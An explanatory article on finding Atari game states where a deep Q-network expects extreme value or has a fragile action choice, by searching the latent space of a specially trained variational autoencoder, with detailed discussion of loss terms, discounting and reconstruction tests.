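# Using a generative model to find states where an Atari agent expects extreme value or has a fragile choice of action

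## What the search looks for and what it needs

One way to study a neural network that has learned to play a video game is to generate game screens that make its output extreme. The network may assign these screens a very high or very low value, or value one action far above another. A second network, trained on pictures of the game, generates the screens.

In the Atari game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots enemy submarines and sharks, and picks up divers. Oxygen runs down at a constant rate, and the submarine blows up if it does not surface in time, according to the Farama Foundation's *Seaquest* page, which documents the game for researchers. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, searched for Seaquest screens on which their trained agent rated a particular joystick move highly. Many of the screens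 they found showed a nearly empty oxygen bar. A person would know from such a screen that the submarine has to go up, but the screen alone cannot show whether the agent's ratings reflect that. These screens did lead the researchers to a flaw that appeared in real play.

### The agent and its Q-values

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent improves by trying actions and receiving rewards. The standard Atari design goes back to *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), in which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained a deep Q-network, or DQN, to play seven games from the screen and the score.

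An Atari 2600 picture measures 210 by 160 pixels, and the emulator produces 60 of them a second. Mnih and colleagues converted each picture to grayscale, shrank it and cropped it to 84 by 84 pixels, which leaves 7,056 brightness values. A single picture doesn't show movement, such as which way the ball in Pong is going, so they gave the network the last four frames. The network picked an action on every fourth frame, about 15 times a second, and the emulator repeated that action in between. For Space Invaders they used every third frame, because the lasers blink at a rate that made them invisible on every fourth. Rupprecht and colleagues kept the 84-by-84 grayscale format for their Atari agents.

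The state is the situation in which the agent has to act. Strictly, it is the whole history of screens and actions, but the agent uses a stack of recent frames instead. An action is a joystick input; Seaquest has 18, including combinations with the fire button. The reward is the change in score that follows an action. During training, Mnih and colleagues counted every gain as +1 and every loss as −1, so an agent trained this way cannot distinguish small gains from large ones. A policy is the rule that maps states to actions.

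A DQN gets its policy from Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state, written $Q(s,a)$, is the network's estimate of the future reward if the agent takes that action now and plays as well as it can afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. The network computes one Q-value per action in a single pass over the stacked frames, and the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value.

Suppose that for one Seaquest screen the network outputs values of 2.1 for "up", 1.9 for "left", 0.4 for "down", and between 0.4 and 1.9 for every other action. The agent goes up. The spread, which is the highest value minus the lowest, is 1.7. A state with a large spread is decisive, because the best action has a much higher value than the worst. The top-two gap, which is the highest value minus the second highest, is only 0.2. When this gap is small, the choice is fragile, because a slight change in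 the picture could make the agent choose the other action, in this case "left". A state can be both decisive and fragile, as this one would be if 1.7 were a large spread for the game.

Q-values track events in the game closely enough to be worth searching over. Mnih and colleagues plotted a short stretch of Seaquest in which the network's predicted value jumped when an enemy appeared at the left of the screen, peaked as the agent's torpedo was about to hit it, and fell back once the enemy was gone.

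They are still estimates, and the network learns them partly from itself. After each action, training moves $Q(s,a)$ toward the target

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, explained below. The second term is the network's own opinion of the next state. Because the formula takes a maximum over noisy estimates, it tends to pick out the ones that are too high, and the errors feed back into training. Rupprecht and colleagues used a double DQN, a variant that *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) introduced to reduce this bias. It does not remove it: Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, report that double DQN's two estimators remain correlated and that overestimation persists. So when a search turns up a screen with a huge Q-value, the screen is certainly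 one that the network rates highly. Whether the agent would go on to score from there is a separate matter.

Not every agent has Q-values. In an actor-critic agent, the actor outputs a probability for each action, and the critic outputs a single value for the whole state. The Atari agents in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) produced both from the last layer of one network, with one output per action for the actor and one extra output for the critic. A search on such an agent can look for states with a high or low value, or for states where one action takes nearly all the probability. It cannot measure how much worse the agent rates the second-best action, because the network doesn't compute a separate value for each action.

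### How far ahead the agent's values reach

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. The quantity that a Q-value estimates is

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots,$$

so a reward $k$ decisions away counts for $\gamma^k$ of its face value. The weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, and researchers use that sum as a rough horizon. For $\gamma = 0.95$, the value in the main study, it is $1/(1-0.95) = 20$ decisions. Most Atari work uses 0.99, for a horizon of 100, as *Observe and Look Further* (2018) notes; that paper's own agent used 0.999.

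| Discount factor | Horizon (decisions) | Weight of a reward 20 decisions away | 60 decisions away | 100 decisions away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 36% | 4.6% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 82% | 55% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 98% | 94% | 90% |

A reward just past the horizon still has some weight. But at 15 decisions a second and a discount factor of 0.95 per decision, a reward four seconds (60 decisions) away has lost more than 95% of its weight.

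The discount factor limits how much the agent can lose by running out of oxygen. Points are the only reward in Seaquest, so suffocating carries no direct penalty and only cuts off later points. If an agent earns a reward of 1 every ten decisions on average, all its future reward is worth about $0.1 \times 20 = 2$ at a discount factor of 0.95, and that is the most it can lose by suffocating. At 0.99, it can lose up to 10.

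There is some evidence that trained agents behave this way. In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained actor-critic agents with different discount factors and mapped which parts of the screen affected their output. In their Seaquest example, the agent with a factor of 0.9 responded mainly to an enemy closing in from the left, while agents at 0.99 and 0.9999 also responded to the oxygen bar. The agent at 0.9 scored 15% higher than the one at 0.99, so ignoring the bar is not obviously a mistake in every state. The researchers did not test 0.95 and used a different training algorithm, so the result applies only loosely to a double DQN. Still, it suggests that an agent's indifference to a half-empty bar could result directly from its discount factor. Discounting is a much weaker explanation when the bar is almost empty, because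 the explosion is then close.

A low discount factor makes training steadier. François-Lavet, Fonteneau and Ernst (2015), in *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning*, started DQNs at a low factor and raised it gradually to 0.99, which sped up learning on four of five games. When they raised it much past 0.99, scores fell badly and the networks overestimated their values. They also noted that an agent with a low factor, which looks only a short way ahead, explores less and can settle into a mediocre strategy.

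### The network that draws the screens

The search also needs a way to produce screens, so Rupprecht and colleagues adapted a variational autoencoder, a design that Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds an approximation of the picture from that list. In the main study the list has 100 numbers, so each possible list is a point in a 100-dimensional latent space. The decoder can turn any point in that space into a picture.

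An ordinary autoencoder is bad at generating new images because its encoder can map the real frames to a few tight clusters with large gaps between them. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) notes that points in these gaps decode to meaningless output. A search that ended in a gap would therefore return a meaningless image.

The variational version deals with this by encoding each frame as a small cloud in latent space. The encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for each of the 100 numbers. Training then draws a random point from the cloud, $z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is fresh noise from a standard normal distribution (mean 0 and variance 1), and the decoder has to rebuild the frame from $z$. Since the noise changes every time, every point in the cloud has to decode to something close to the original frame, and nearby points end up decoding to similar pictures.

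Left alone, the encoder would shrink the clouds to dots and bring back the gaps. So training adds a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, that measures how far each cloud is from the standard normal distribution. For one latent number it equals

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right).$$

A mean of 0 with a standard deviation of 1 has no penalty. A mean of 3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a tiny cloud far from the center, has a penalty of about 6.3. The encoder can still produce such a cloud when it is necessary for a frame, but the clouds mostly cluster around the origin and overlap. After training, a researcher can draw 100 random numbers from the standard normal distribution, feed them to the decoder, and usually get something that looks like the game. The search starts from these random draws.

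### Changing the input and leaving the weights alone

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The computer calculates how the error would change if each weight rose slightly, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. The training data stay fixed throughout.

The search swaps the two roles. The agent's weights and the decoder's weights stay frozen, and the latent numbers change. At each step the decoder draws a picture from the current numbers, the agent rates it, and the computer works out how the rating would change if each latent number rose slightly. Suppose the goal is a high Q-value for "left", and raising the seventh latent number by one unit would raise that Q-value by 0.5 at the current rate. With a step size of 0.1, the search raises the seventh number by 0.05, which should add roughly 0.025 to the Q-value. It adjusts the other 99 in the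 same step, then draws the new picture and starts again. (In the main study the search adjusts a mean and a standard deviation for each latent number, which doubles the count but leaves the idea unchanged.)

The search has to trace the effect of a latent number through to the agent's output, so every stage in between must be differentiable. The generator in the main study produces color screens because people find them easier to read, but the agent needs grayscale. Rupprecht and colleagues therefore put a differentiable color-to-gray conversion between the two.

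The method needs a generator because, for game-playing agents, running the same procedure directly on the pixels produces images that drive the output to the desired value but look nothing like the game.

### The procedure in five steps

1. Collect frames. Run the agent in the game and save the screens. Rupprecht and colleagues saved 10,000 for each generator, with the agent set to act at random with probability 0.1, which adds some variety to its usual play.
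2. Train the generator on those frames, until the decoder can rebuild them well enough for the agent to respond as it does to the originals.
3. Choose a target function. This is the number, computed from the agent's output, that the search will push up or down: the Q-value of one action, the highest Q-value of all, the spread, and so on. The choice decides what kind of state comes back.
4. Search. Draw a random starting point in latent space and follow the gradient of the target function, with a penalty for straying far from the standard normal distribution. Repeat from other starting points, since different starts can end at different screens.
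5. Check in the real game. Look through the images for a pattern, turn it into a prediction about how the agent will behave, and run the agent to see whether it does.

The agent needs no retraining or special design. The researcher needs its weights to compute the gradient that the search follows, so the method in this form cannot examine an agent that is available only as a finished program. The game has to run only during the first and last steps.

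In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues searched a latent space to find pictures that strongly activate an image classifier. Rupprecht began applying the idea to reinforcement learning as an intern at the Montreal institute Mila, and published the work with colleagues at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2020. The group had looked for earlier attempts to synthesize inputs for game-playing agents this way and found none.

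At the time, researchers mostly relied on saliency maps, which show which parts of a frame matter to the network. Greydanus and colleagues made theirs by blurring a frame one small patch at a time and measuring how much the agent's output changed. For a Pong agent that nearly always won, the map showed that as the ball came toward the agent, its output depended on its own paddle and hardly at all on the ball. They concluded that the agent had memorized a sequence of moves that beat its predictable opponent. But a researcher has to choose a frame before making a saliency map. A map of a Seaquest screen with full oxygen shows what the agent responds to when oxygen is full, so a researcher who never picks a low-oxygen frame will learn nothing about how the agent responds to low oxygen. The latent search starts with the response the researcher wants to study and generates a frame that produces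 it.

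## Why a generator is needed and how to train it

A gradient search can also start from random noise and adjust the brightness of each pixel instead of the latent numbers. This procedure, called activation maximization, needs no generator or recorded frames. It has produced recognizable pictures from networks that classify photographs, but with game-playing agents it has mostly produced pictures that people can't interpret.

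### Searching over pixels

Part of the difficulty is that very few of the possible pictures are game frames. An 84-by-84 grayscale frame with 256 brightness levels takes 56,448 bits, so there are $2^{56{,}448}$ possible pictures. The whole memory of an Atari 2600 holds 1,024 bits, and those bits contain the complete state of the game, as Such, Madhavan and colleagues note in *An Atari Model Zoo* (2018). A game therefore has at most $2^{1{,}024}$ different states to show. A high Q-value is a single condition, and a vast number of pictures that are not game frames satisfy it. A picture that satisfies it but resembles nothing in the game is a fooling example. The agent saw only game frames during training, so training never corrected its Q-values for other pictures.

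Rupprecht and colleagues tried the pixel search on a DQN and got fooling examples. They then added standard computer-vision regularizers, which penalize differences between neighboring pixels (total variation), blur the picture during the search, or smooth each update before applying it. They also shifted, rotated, rescaled and cropped the picture at random, so that it had to raise the output in many slightly different versions. The results were about as bad as before. These methods encode general facts about photographs, such as that neighboring pixels tend to be alike, but nothing about any particular game. Smoothness is also a poor assumption for Atari screens, where the most important object can be a sharp-edged dot.

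At least one attempt partly worked. In *Visual Diagnostics for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Development*, Luo, Green and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated drone to collect cubes by moving left, forward or right. They compared a good network, one that had barely been trained, and one that never went left. For each network, they optimized the pixels of an image to maximize the probability of each action. The good network gave readable pictures, in which a cube blocked the camera's view on the side that matched the action. With the barely trained network, noise triggered all three actions equally. With the network that never went left, only the picture for "right" made sense.

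The drone's task probably helped, because the network only has to detect where a large object blocks the view, and one coarse patch is enough to show that. Luo and colleagues also knew beforehand which of their networks was bad. Without knowing this, noise is hard to interpret, because it can come from an untrained network, as it did here, or from a failed search on a trained one.

Such and colleagues got mixed results on Atari when they optimized the full stack of four frames (28,224 numbers) for a DQN and for Rainbow, a more elaborate descendant of the DQN. For most pictures they used random shifts as the only regularizer, but for some they added a smoothness penalty and a penalty that drives irrelevant pixels to zero. Rainbow outputs probabilities for different amounts of future reward instead of one Q-value per action. In Seaquest, the picture that maximized its first output, which in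 effect stands for a very low reward, seemed to show the submarine's location and the seabed. Maximizing or minimizing the DQN's Q-values, which a search for states of extreme value in a DQN has to use, produced nothing comparable.

Such and colleagues also applied the method to units inside the network. One unit in a Seaquest agent followed the player's submarine during real play. Uber's *Creating a Zoo of Atari-Playing Agents* (2019), the team's own account of the project, shows the picture the search produced for this unit, a screen tiled with blobs that look a little like submarines. When the team fed this picture back into the network, the unit's filter responded strongly at every position. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter across the whole screen, so the picture with the strongest total response repeats one pattern everywhere, whereas a real Seaquest screen has only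 one player's submarine. They suggested constraining the search with a generative model of Atari frames, and Rupprecht and colleagues took this approach.

The most persistent attempt to optimize pixels directly came in 2020, on CoinRun, a platform game in which a program builds each level at random and the agent has to reach a coin. The researchers' agent was strong, failing about one level in 200. Optimizing pixels for its internal units gave shapeless clouds of color in every layer except the first, which computes only simple functions of the input. The researchers tried larger and smaller random shifts, a penalty on extreme colors, and different quantities to maximize. They also retrained the agent on a version of the game with randomly generated artwork, added noise to its images, and briefly tried training it on images designed to fool it. Only the penalty visibly changed the pictures,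 by shrinking the area of extreme color.

Even a clear picture of what a unit responds to would not show how much the unit matters. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) applied activation maximization to agents that control a robot arm. Disabling one first-layer filter lowered the agent's success rate from 81% to 72%, even though the filter's picture was almost black, which suggested that it did nothing.

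### Simple features or visual shortcuts

Rupprecht and colleagues attribute the failure to the agent's features, which they consider too simple to reconstruct a meaningful frame. An image classifier must distinguish many kinds of objects in varied photographs, so it contains a lot of information about what those objects look like. A Pong agent may need little more than detectors for a few bright rectangles, and a pixel search can only recover information the network contains.

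The CoinRun researchers had reason to look for another explanation, because the agent clearly did detect objects. When they checked which recorded frames activated its units most, they found units that picked out coins, buzzsaws and other objects. They believe the agent uses visual shortcuts. A unit might recognize a coin by a small pattern of pixels that, in this game, almost always belongs to a coin. The shortcut works on the narrow range of images the game produces, but the search ranges over all possible images, where the same pattern can occur in any jumble of pixels.

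Some of their other observations fit this account. In one frame, ten combinations of screen position and feature accounted for more than 80% of the influence on the agent's value estimate. During ordinary play, a curved yellow-brown shape next to a wall briefly raised the agent's estimated chance of success from 95% to 98%, because the network misidentified it as a coin. The retraining with random artwork fits less well. If a lack of visual variety causes the shortcuts, more variety should have improved the pictures, but it did not. The researchers answer that simple shortcuts are still enough to solve the modified game, which may be true but makes their account harder to test.

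*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric* (2025) describes a striking failure in which Pong agents learn a different kind of shortcut, basing their actions primarily on the opponent. Such an agent can win without having learned much about the ball.

The two explanations overlap, because a detector that checks a handful of pixels is both simple and a shortcut. The submarine unit is some evidence for shortcuts, since it worked well in real play, yet the pixel search for it still could not produce an image that looked like a Seaquest screen. Under either explanation, the search needs a generator trained on game frames, which supplies the appearance of the game in place of the agent and keeps the search close to images that look like real frames.

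This makes the generated frames harder to interpret. If the agent contains too little information to draw a frame, most of what a viewer recognizes in it comes from the generator. For example, a diver in the corner of a generated Seaquest screen may have raised the Q-value, or it may be there only because the training frames often had a diver in that corner when the submarine was in that position.

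### How an ordinary autoencoder loses the ball

A low-dimensional latent space suits Atari games well in one respect. Tucker, Gleave and Russell point out in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (2018) that a moment in Pong can be described by the positions and velocities of the ball and paddles and the two scores. That is about ten numbers, far fewer than 100. But when they trained standard autoencoders on game frames, many failed to capture the position of a ball or paddle, and the object often vanished from the decoded picture.

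The arithmetic of the usual training loss explains why. A standard autoencoder learns by reducing the squared difference between each original pixel and its reconstruction, added up over the frame. Suppose the ball covers two of the 7,056 pixels and differs from the background by 0.6, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. If the decoder leaves the ball out, the squared error is

$$2 \times 0.6^2 = 0.72.$$

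If it draws the ball perfectly but makes the whole frame 1% of the scale too bright, the squared error is

$$7{,}056 \times 0.01^2 \approx 0.71.$$

A change in brightness that a viewer would not notice produces almost the same loss as a missing ball, even though a Pong frame is useless without the ball.

Drawing the ball in the wrong place increases the loss more than leaving it out, because it adds one error where the ball should be and another where it was drawn, for a total of 1.44. If the decoder can only draw a full ball or none, leaving it out gives a lower expected error unless the decoder can place it correctly more than half the time. If the decoder can vary the brightness, it minimizes the expected error by drawing a faint smear over the likely positions.

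A bigger network helps. *Drama* (2024) trained world models, networks that predict how a game will continue, in two sizes. In Breakout, the smaller one frequently omitted the ball, while the larger one drew it in most frames. The smaller model kept the ball in Pong, which the researchers attribute to Pong's lack of multicolored bricks. But large size and general training don't guarantee success. In *From Observations to Events* (2026), a pretrained Stable Diffusion model lost track of the Breakout ball even with frames enlarged to 512 by 512 pixels.

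### The three terms of the loss

Rupprecht and colleagues kept a small network and changed the loss. Write $s$ for a real frame and $\hat{s}$ for its reconstruction. The generator learns by reducing

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \mathcal{L}_p(s) + \eta\,\mathcal{L}_a(s) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(s),$$

with $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 0.0001$. The first term compares the pictures, the second compares the agent's responses to them, and the third is the Kullback–Leibler penalty that keeps the latent space free of gaps.

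**The weighted picture error.** Pixel by pixel, the first term is

$$\mathcal{L}_p(s) = \sum_i w_i\,(\hat{s}_i - s_i)^2, \qquad w_i = \frac{|\nabla\pi(s)_i|}{\sum_j |\nabla\pi(s)_j|}.$$

Here $|\nabla\pi(s)_i|$ is the saliency of pixel $i$, a measure of how strongly that pixel affects the agent's output. The weights add up to 1, so the term is a weighted average of the squared errors. If the two ball pixels together hold 20% of the saliency, leaving out the ball adds $0.2 \times 0.6^2 = 0.072$, about 700 times the roughly 0.0001 it would add in an unweighted average over the frame. A 1% error in overall brightness still adds only 0.0001.

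The saliency maps come from guided backpropagation. Ordinary backpropagation computes how the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. The guided version discards negative signals on the way back through the network, which gives cleaner maps. Rupprecht and colleagues blurred the maps with a five-pixel averaging filter. In eight randomly chosen Seaquest frames, most of the weight fell on the player's submarine and nearby enemies.

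For a DQN, the formula uses the gradient of the highest Q-value, so a pixel that affects only the value of a rejected action can get little weight. However, a search for states with a large spread in Q-values depends on the lowest Q-value as much as on the highest.

**The difference in the agent's output.** The second term partly makes up for this, because it covers every action:

$$\mathcal{L}_a(s) = \lVert A(s) - A(\hat{s}) \rVert^2,$$

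where $A$ is the agent's full output, which for a DQN is the list of all its Q-values. During training, the agent rates the real frame and the reconstruction, and the generator's weights change so as to bring the two lists closer together. The agent's own weights stay frozen.

A reconstruction can closely match the agent's values and still change its choice of action. Suppose the agent gives 2.1 to "up" and 1.9 to "left" on a Seaquest screen, but 1.9 to "up" and 2.0 to "left" on the reconstruction, with all other values unchanged. The agent now goes left instead of up. The squared differences are 0.04 and 0.01, and after multiplication by $\eta$ they add 0.00005 to the loss, half as much as a 1% brightness error. A generator can therefore have a low loss and still get the action wrong in fragile states, where the two highest values are close. The term's effective strength also varies between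 games, because Rupprecht and colleagues used the same $\eta$ for all of them and Q-values are larger in some than in others.

The loss term that matches the agent's output is not enough on its own. Many different pictures produce the same output, so a generator trained only on this term could produce fooling examples. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) makes this point about a similar pair of losses for camera-based controllers, where the picture error keeps the generated image close to the real one.

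The third term, the Kullback–Leibler penalty, works as in any variational autoencoder. Its weight $\lambda$ is small, which leaves the encoder room to store details. If each of the 100 latent numbers has a penalty of 1 and the penalties are summed, as is usual, the term contributes $100 \times 0.0001 = 0.01$, as much as a 10% brightness error on the salient pixels. With a much larger $\lambda$, the encoder would reduce the penalty by storing less about each frame, and could easily lose the exact position of a small object. A much smaller $\lambda$ could leave gaps in the latent space.

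### Architecture and settings

Rupprecht and colleagues used these settings for all their Atari games:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Training data | 10,000 frames from the agent's own play, with random actions at probability 0.1 |
| Latent space | 100 dimensions |
| Encoder | Four 3-by-3 convolutions with stride 2 (32, 64, 128 and 256 filters), each with batch normalization and a ReLU |
| Decoder | The same stages in reverse, with deconvolutions |
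| Optimizer | Adam, learning rate 0.001 |
| Batch size | 16 |
| Training length | 2,000 epochs |
| Weight of the agent-output term, $\eta$ | 0.001 |
| Weight of the Kullback–Leibler term, $\lambda$ | 0.0001 |
| Training time | About four hours on one Titan Xp graphics card |

A stride of 2 means the filter moves two pixels at a time, so each encoder stage halves the height and width of the picture. After the fourth stage, a fully connected layer outputs the 100 means and the logarithms of the 100 variances. Each decoder stage doubles the height and width, up to 128 by 128 pixels. The generator then keeps the central 84 by 84 pixels, discarding 22 pixels on every side.

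The agent sees gray values, each a weighted sum of the decoder's red, green and blue, so different colors can produce the same gray. Only the picture error keeps the colors right. During the search, changing a color without changing its gray value has no effect on the agent, so an oddly colored enemy in a generated frame is not evidence about the agent's behavior.

With 10,000 frames and batches of 16, an epoch takes 625 updates, and the full training takes 1.25 million. The data set is small in comparison, since 10,000 decisions at 15 a second are about 11 minutes of play. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), which also trained a generator on Atari frames, let its agent play for 25 million steps, with random actions at probability 0.2. More frames and more random actions both make rare situations more likely to appear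 in the training data. A generator trained on 11 minutes of one agent's play has few examples to learn from for the parts of the game that the agent seldom reaches.

Rupprecht and colleagues acknowledge that fixed settings don't suit every game equally, and that some generators for visually complex games would give sharper images after longer training. They also got reasonable images for *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the DQN had not learned a meaningful policy, so good-looking images don't show that an agent is competent.

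### One frame or a stack

A DQN normally receives four frames at once so that it can detect movement. For their Atari experiments, Rupprecht and colleagues give the agent's input size as 84 by 84 pixels and say that they trained the generator on color frames, but they do not say whether one latent vector produces one frame or four. In their driving simulator, the generator produced all eight frames that the agent received as input.

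Whether the decoder draws one frame or all four frames of the agent's input affects what a generated state means. If it draws one, the simplest way to fill the input is to copy that frame four times. In Pong, the agent then sees a motionless ball, which hardly ever happens in the game, so its Q-values for that input are weak evidence about real play. If the decoder draws all four frames from one latent vector, the ball can move from frame to frame. But the generator has to place it correctly in all four, because a small error in one changes the ball's apparent speed or direction.

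Such and colleagues optimized all four frames in their pixel search. *Counterfactual State Explanations* trained its generator on only the current color frame, although its agent received four grayscale ones. The older frames may matter less, since Such and colleagues found that agents trained by gradient methods had larger first-layer weights for the current frame than for earlier ones. The imbalance varied by game, and the earlier frames still mattered. Generating all four frames is the safer design for a game with fast-moving objects.

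### Letting the agent play through the generator

Rupprecht and colleagues tested their generators by putting them between the game and the agent. The real game runs as usual, but the generator encodes and decodes each screen, and the agent sees only the reconstruction. If the reconstructions preserve everything the agent needs, its score should not change. The researchers compared a generator trained with the full loss to an ordinary variational autoencoder and to a version with the saliency weighting but no agent-output term. The figures are average scores over 20 runs.

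| What the agent sees | Pong | Atlantis | Q*bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real frames | 14 | 108 | 64 |
| Reconstructions, ordinary autoencoder | −8 | 95 | 26 |
| Reconstructions, saliency weighting only | 4 | 98 | 28 |
| Reconstructions, full loss | 14 | 109 | 31 |

In Pong, the ball missing from the ordinary autoencoder's output turned a winning agent into a losing one. The agent's score, which is its points minus the opponent's, fell by 22. The saliency weighting recovered 12 of those points, and the agent-output term recovered the other 10.

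In Atlantis, a shooting game, the agent kept 88% of its score even with the ordinary autoencoder, so the score is a weak test of generator quality. The agent also did slightly better on reconstructions than on real frames, 109 against 108. Rupprecht and colleagues treat the score on real frames as an upper limit, so the extra point is presumably due to chance. They do not report variation between runs, so it is hard to know whether the gains of two or three points in Q*bert are real.

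The clear failure was Q*bert, where the agent lost more than half of its score. The full loss recovered only 5 of the 38 points lost with the ordinary autoencoder. The generator fails to reproduce something that the agent needs, possibly the pattern of colors on the board. The player hops around a pyramid of 28 cubes and changes their colors, and 28 cubes with two colors each allow about 268 million patterns. A generator trained on 10,000 frames might easily draw a more typical pattern than the one on the screen. Rupprecht and colleagues do not investigate the cause.

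The agent can lose half its score while misreading far fewer than half the frames, because mistakes in a game accumulate. If the agent normally has a 1% chance of a fatal error at each decision, it survives for 100 decisions on average. If the reconstructions raise that chance to 2%, it survives for 50 and its score falls by about half, even though it avoids a fatal error at 98% of its decisions. A researcher can measure the effect on individual decisions by recording real frames, reconstructing them, and counting how often the agent chooses the same action for both. The researcher can also use these frames to check how well the reconstruction preserves the spread or the top-two gap, whichever the search will use. Until someone has done that for Q*bert, a generated Q*bert screen with a high Q-value is weak evidence about how the agent would rate a similar screen in the real game.

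The published test covers three games but not Seaquest, so the generator that produced Seaquest's low-oxygen screens has no reported reconstruction score.

Even a perfect score would apply only to reconstructions of real frames. Training adjusts the decoder for latent vectors that the encoder produces from real frames, but the search moves away from those vectors, toward whatever makes the agent's output extreme. If the decoder makes small errors in some region of the latent space and the agent overreacts to them, the search is likely to end up there. The agent-output term can't prevent this, because it compares a reconstruction with its original, and an optimized frame has no original. A generator can therefore still produce misleading states after passing the test, although failing it is enough to make a generator unsuitable.

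### What the agent ignores

The saliency weighting creates a circular dependence, because it makes the generator accurate where the agent is sensitive, and the researcher then uses the generator to find out what the agent is sensitive to.

Suppose a Seaquest agent ignores sharks. Its saliency map gives them almost no weight, so the picture error hardly changes when the decoder leaves them out. The agent's Q-values don't change either, so the agent-output term doesn't penalize the omission. The generator may then draw sharks faintly or not at all. A researcher who finds no sharks in the lowest-valued screens has correctly found a blind spot, but can't tell from the images whether the agent rated screens with sharks and was indifferent to them, or was never shown any. The problem is more serious when the agent reacts to sharks only in a rare situation that the 10,000 frames barely cover, because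 the generator would then hide a real sensitivity.

The reconstruction test cannot detect when the generator drops objects that the agent ignores, because their absence does not lower the agent's score. In an extreme case, a Pong agent that watched only the opponent's paddle would keep its full score on reconstructions without a ball.

The weighting may be less selective in practice than the formula suggests. Rupprecht and colleagues mention evidence that saliency methods give believable maps even for networks with random weights. This is a serious defect in a method for explaining an agent, but they say they use the maps only to focus the reconstruction, where the defect could even be useful. A map that highlights visible objects regardless of what the agent has learned also gives some weight to objects the agent ignores. The reasonable images from *Montezuma's Revenge* are consistent with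 this, although much of that game's scenery stands still and is easy to draw.

There are several ways to loosen the dependence. *Action-Guided Reachability* also weights its picture error by saliency and deliberately gives up accuracy in the background, but it gives irrelevant pixels a low weight rather than zero. Such a minimum is easy to add to the loss of Rupprecht and colleagues. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) leaves the agent out of the weighting. The researchers decide that the ball matters and locate it in the training frames with SAM2, a program that outlines objects in images. They then add a second error term averaged over the ball's pixels alone, so the ball's size makes no difference. However, someone has to name the important objects in advance, and an overlooked object gets no extra weight.

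Atari games use few colors, so Tucker and colleagues built a decoder that assigns each pixel to one of a small number of classes, each with its own typical brightness, instead of predicting the brightness directly. A faint smear between the ball's brightness and the background's belongs to neither class, so the decoder can't easily produce one as a compromise. This design needs neither an agent nor a list of important objects. The researchers compared it with a conventional autoencoder on Pong frames only by eye, so it is unclear whether an agent could play using the reconstructed frames.

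With any choice of loss, a researcher can check which objects the generator can draw by reconstructing a few hundred frames it has not seen and counting how often each kind of object is preserved. If sharks disappear from half of those reconstructions, the researcher can infer very little about the agent from their absence in the search results.

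## Searching for states of very high or very low value

With a trained generator in place, a researcher can choose a target function and set up the search.

### The search objective

Rupprecht and colleagues search over a normal distribution with a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each of the 100 latent numbers. The decoder draws a frame from $z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is random noise, and the agent rates that frame. If $q$ is the resulting list of Q-values, the search minimizes

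$$E(\mu,\sigma) = T(q) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu,\sigma)$$

by gradient descent on $\mu$ and $\sigma$. $T$ is the target function and $\alpha$ is the weight of the penalty. The penalty is the same Kullback–Leibler divergence as in the generator's training, summed over the latent numbers:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu,\sigma) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{100}\left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_j^2\right).$$

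Here it measures how far the search has moved from the distribution that produces ordinary random screens.

Suppose every standard deviation is 1 and the search shifts the mean by 1 in 10 of the 100 dimensions. Each shifted dimension adds ½ to the penalty and the other 90 add nothing, so the penalty is 5. Shifting a single dimension by about 3.2 gives the same penalty, because the penalty depends on the squares of the shifts. The search therefore tends to adjust many dimensions slightly, unless one of them has an unusually strong effect on the target. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a penalty of 5 adds 0.5 to $E$, so the shift lowers $E$ only if it improves the target by more than 0.5.

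The penalty for narrowing the distribution is much larger. It is about 32 for halving all 100 standard deviations and about 181 for reducing them to 0.1. If they stay near 1, the noise affects the picture as much as a typical shift of the mean does, and one distribution can produce quite different screens. The result then depends on whether the search draws new noise at every step or keeps the first draw, which Rupprecht and colleagues do not specify. With new noise, the target has to improve on average over many pictures, whereas fixed noise lets the search fit a single picture, and another draw from the same distribution may have an ordinary value. Decoding 20 draws from the final distribution and comparing their Q-values would show whether the extreme value holds across the distribution or only for one picture.

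### Choosing the weight of the penalty

The weight $\alpha$ sets how strongly the search penalizes distance from the standard normal distribution relative to changes in Q-values. If a latent number raises the Q-value for "left" by a constant 0.5 per unit, the penalty's pull toward zero, $\alpha\mu$, balances that increase at $\mu = 0.5/\alpha$. A weight of 0.5 lets the number move to 1, which is well within the normal range. A weight of 5 stops it at 0.1, where the Q-value has risen by only 0.05. A weight of 0.05 lets it reach 10, but a standard normal distribution practically never produces a number beyond 4. The decoder has not been trained on values near 10, so it could produce almost any image there. Reusing the training weight of 0.0001 would leave the search practically unrestrained.

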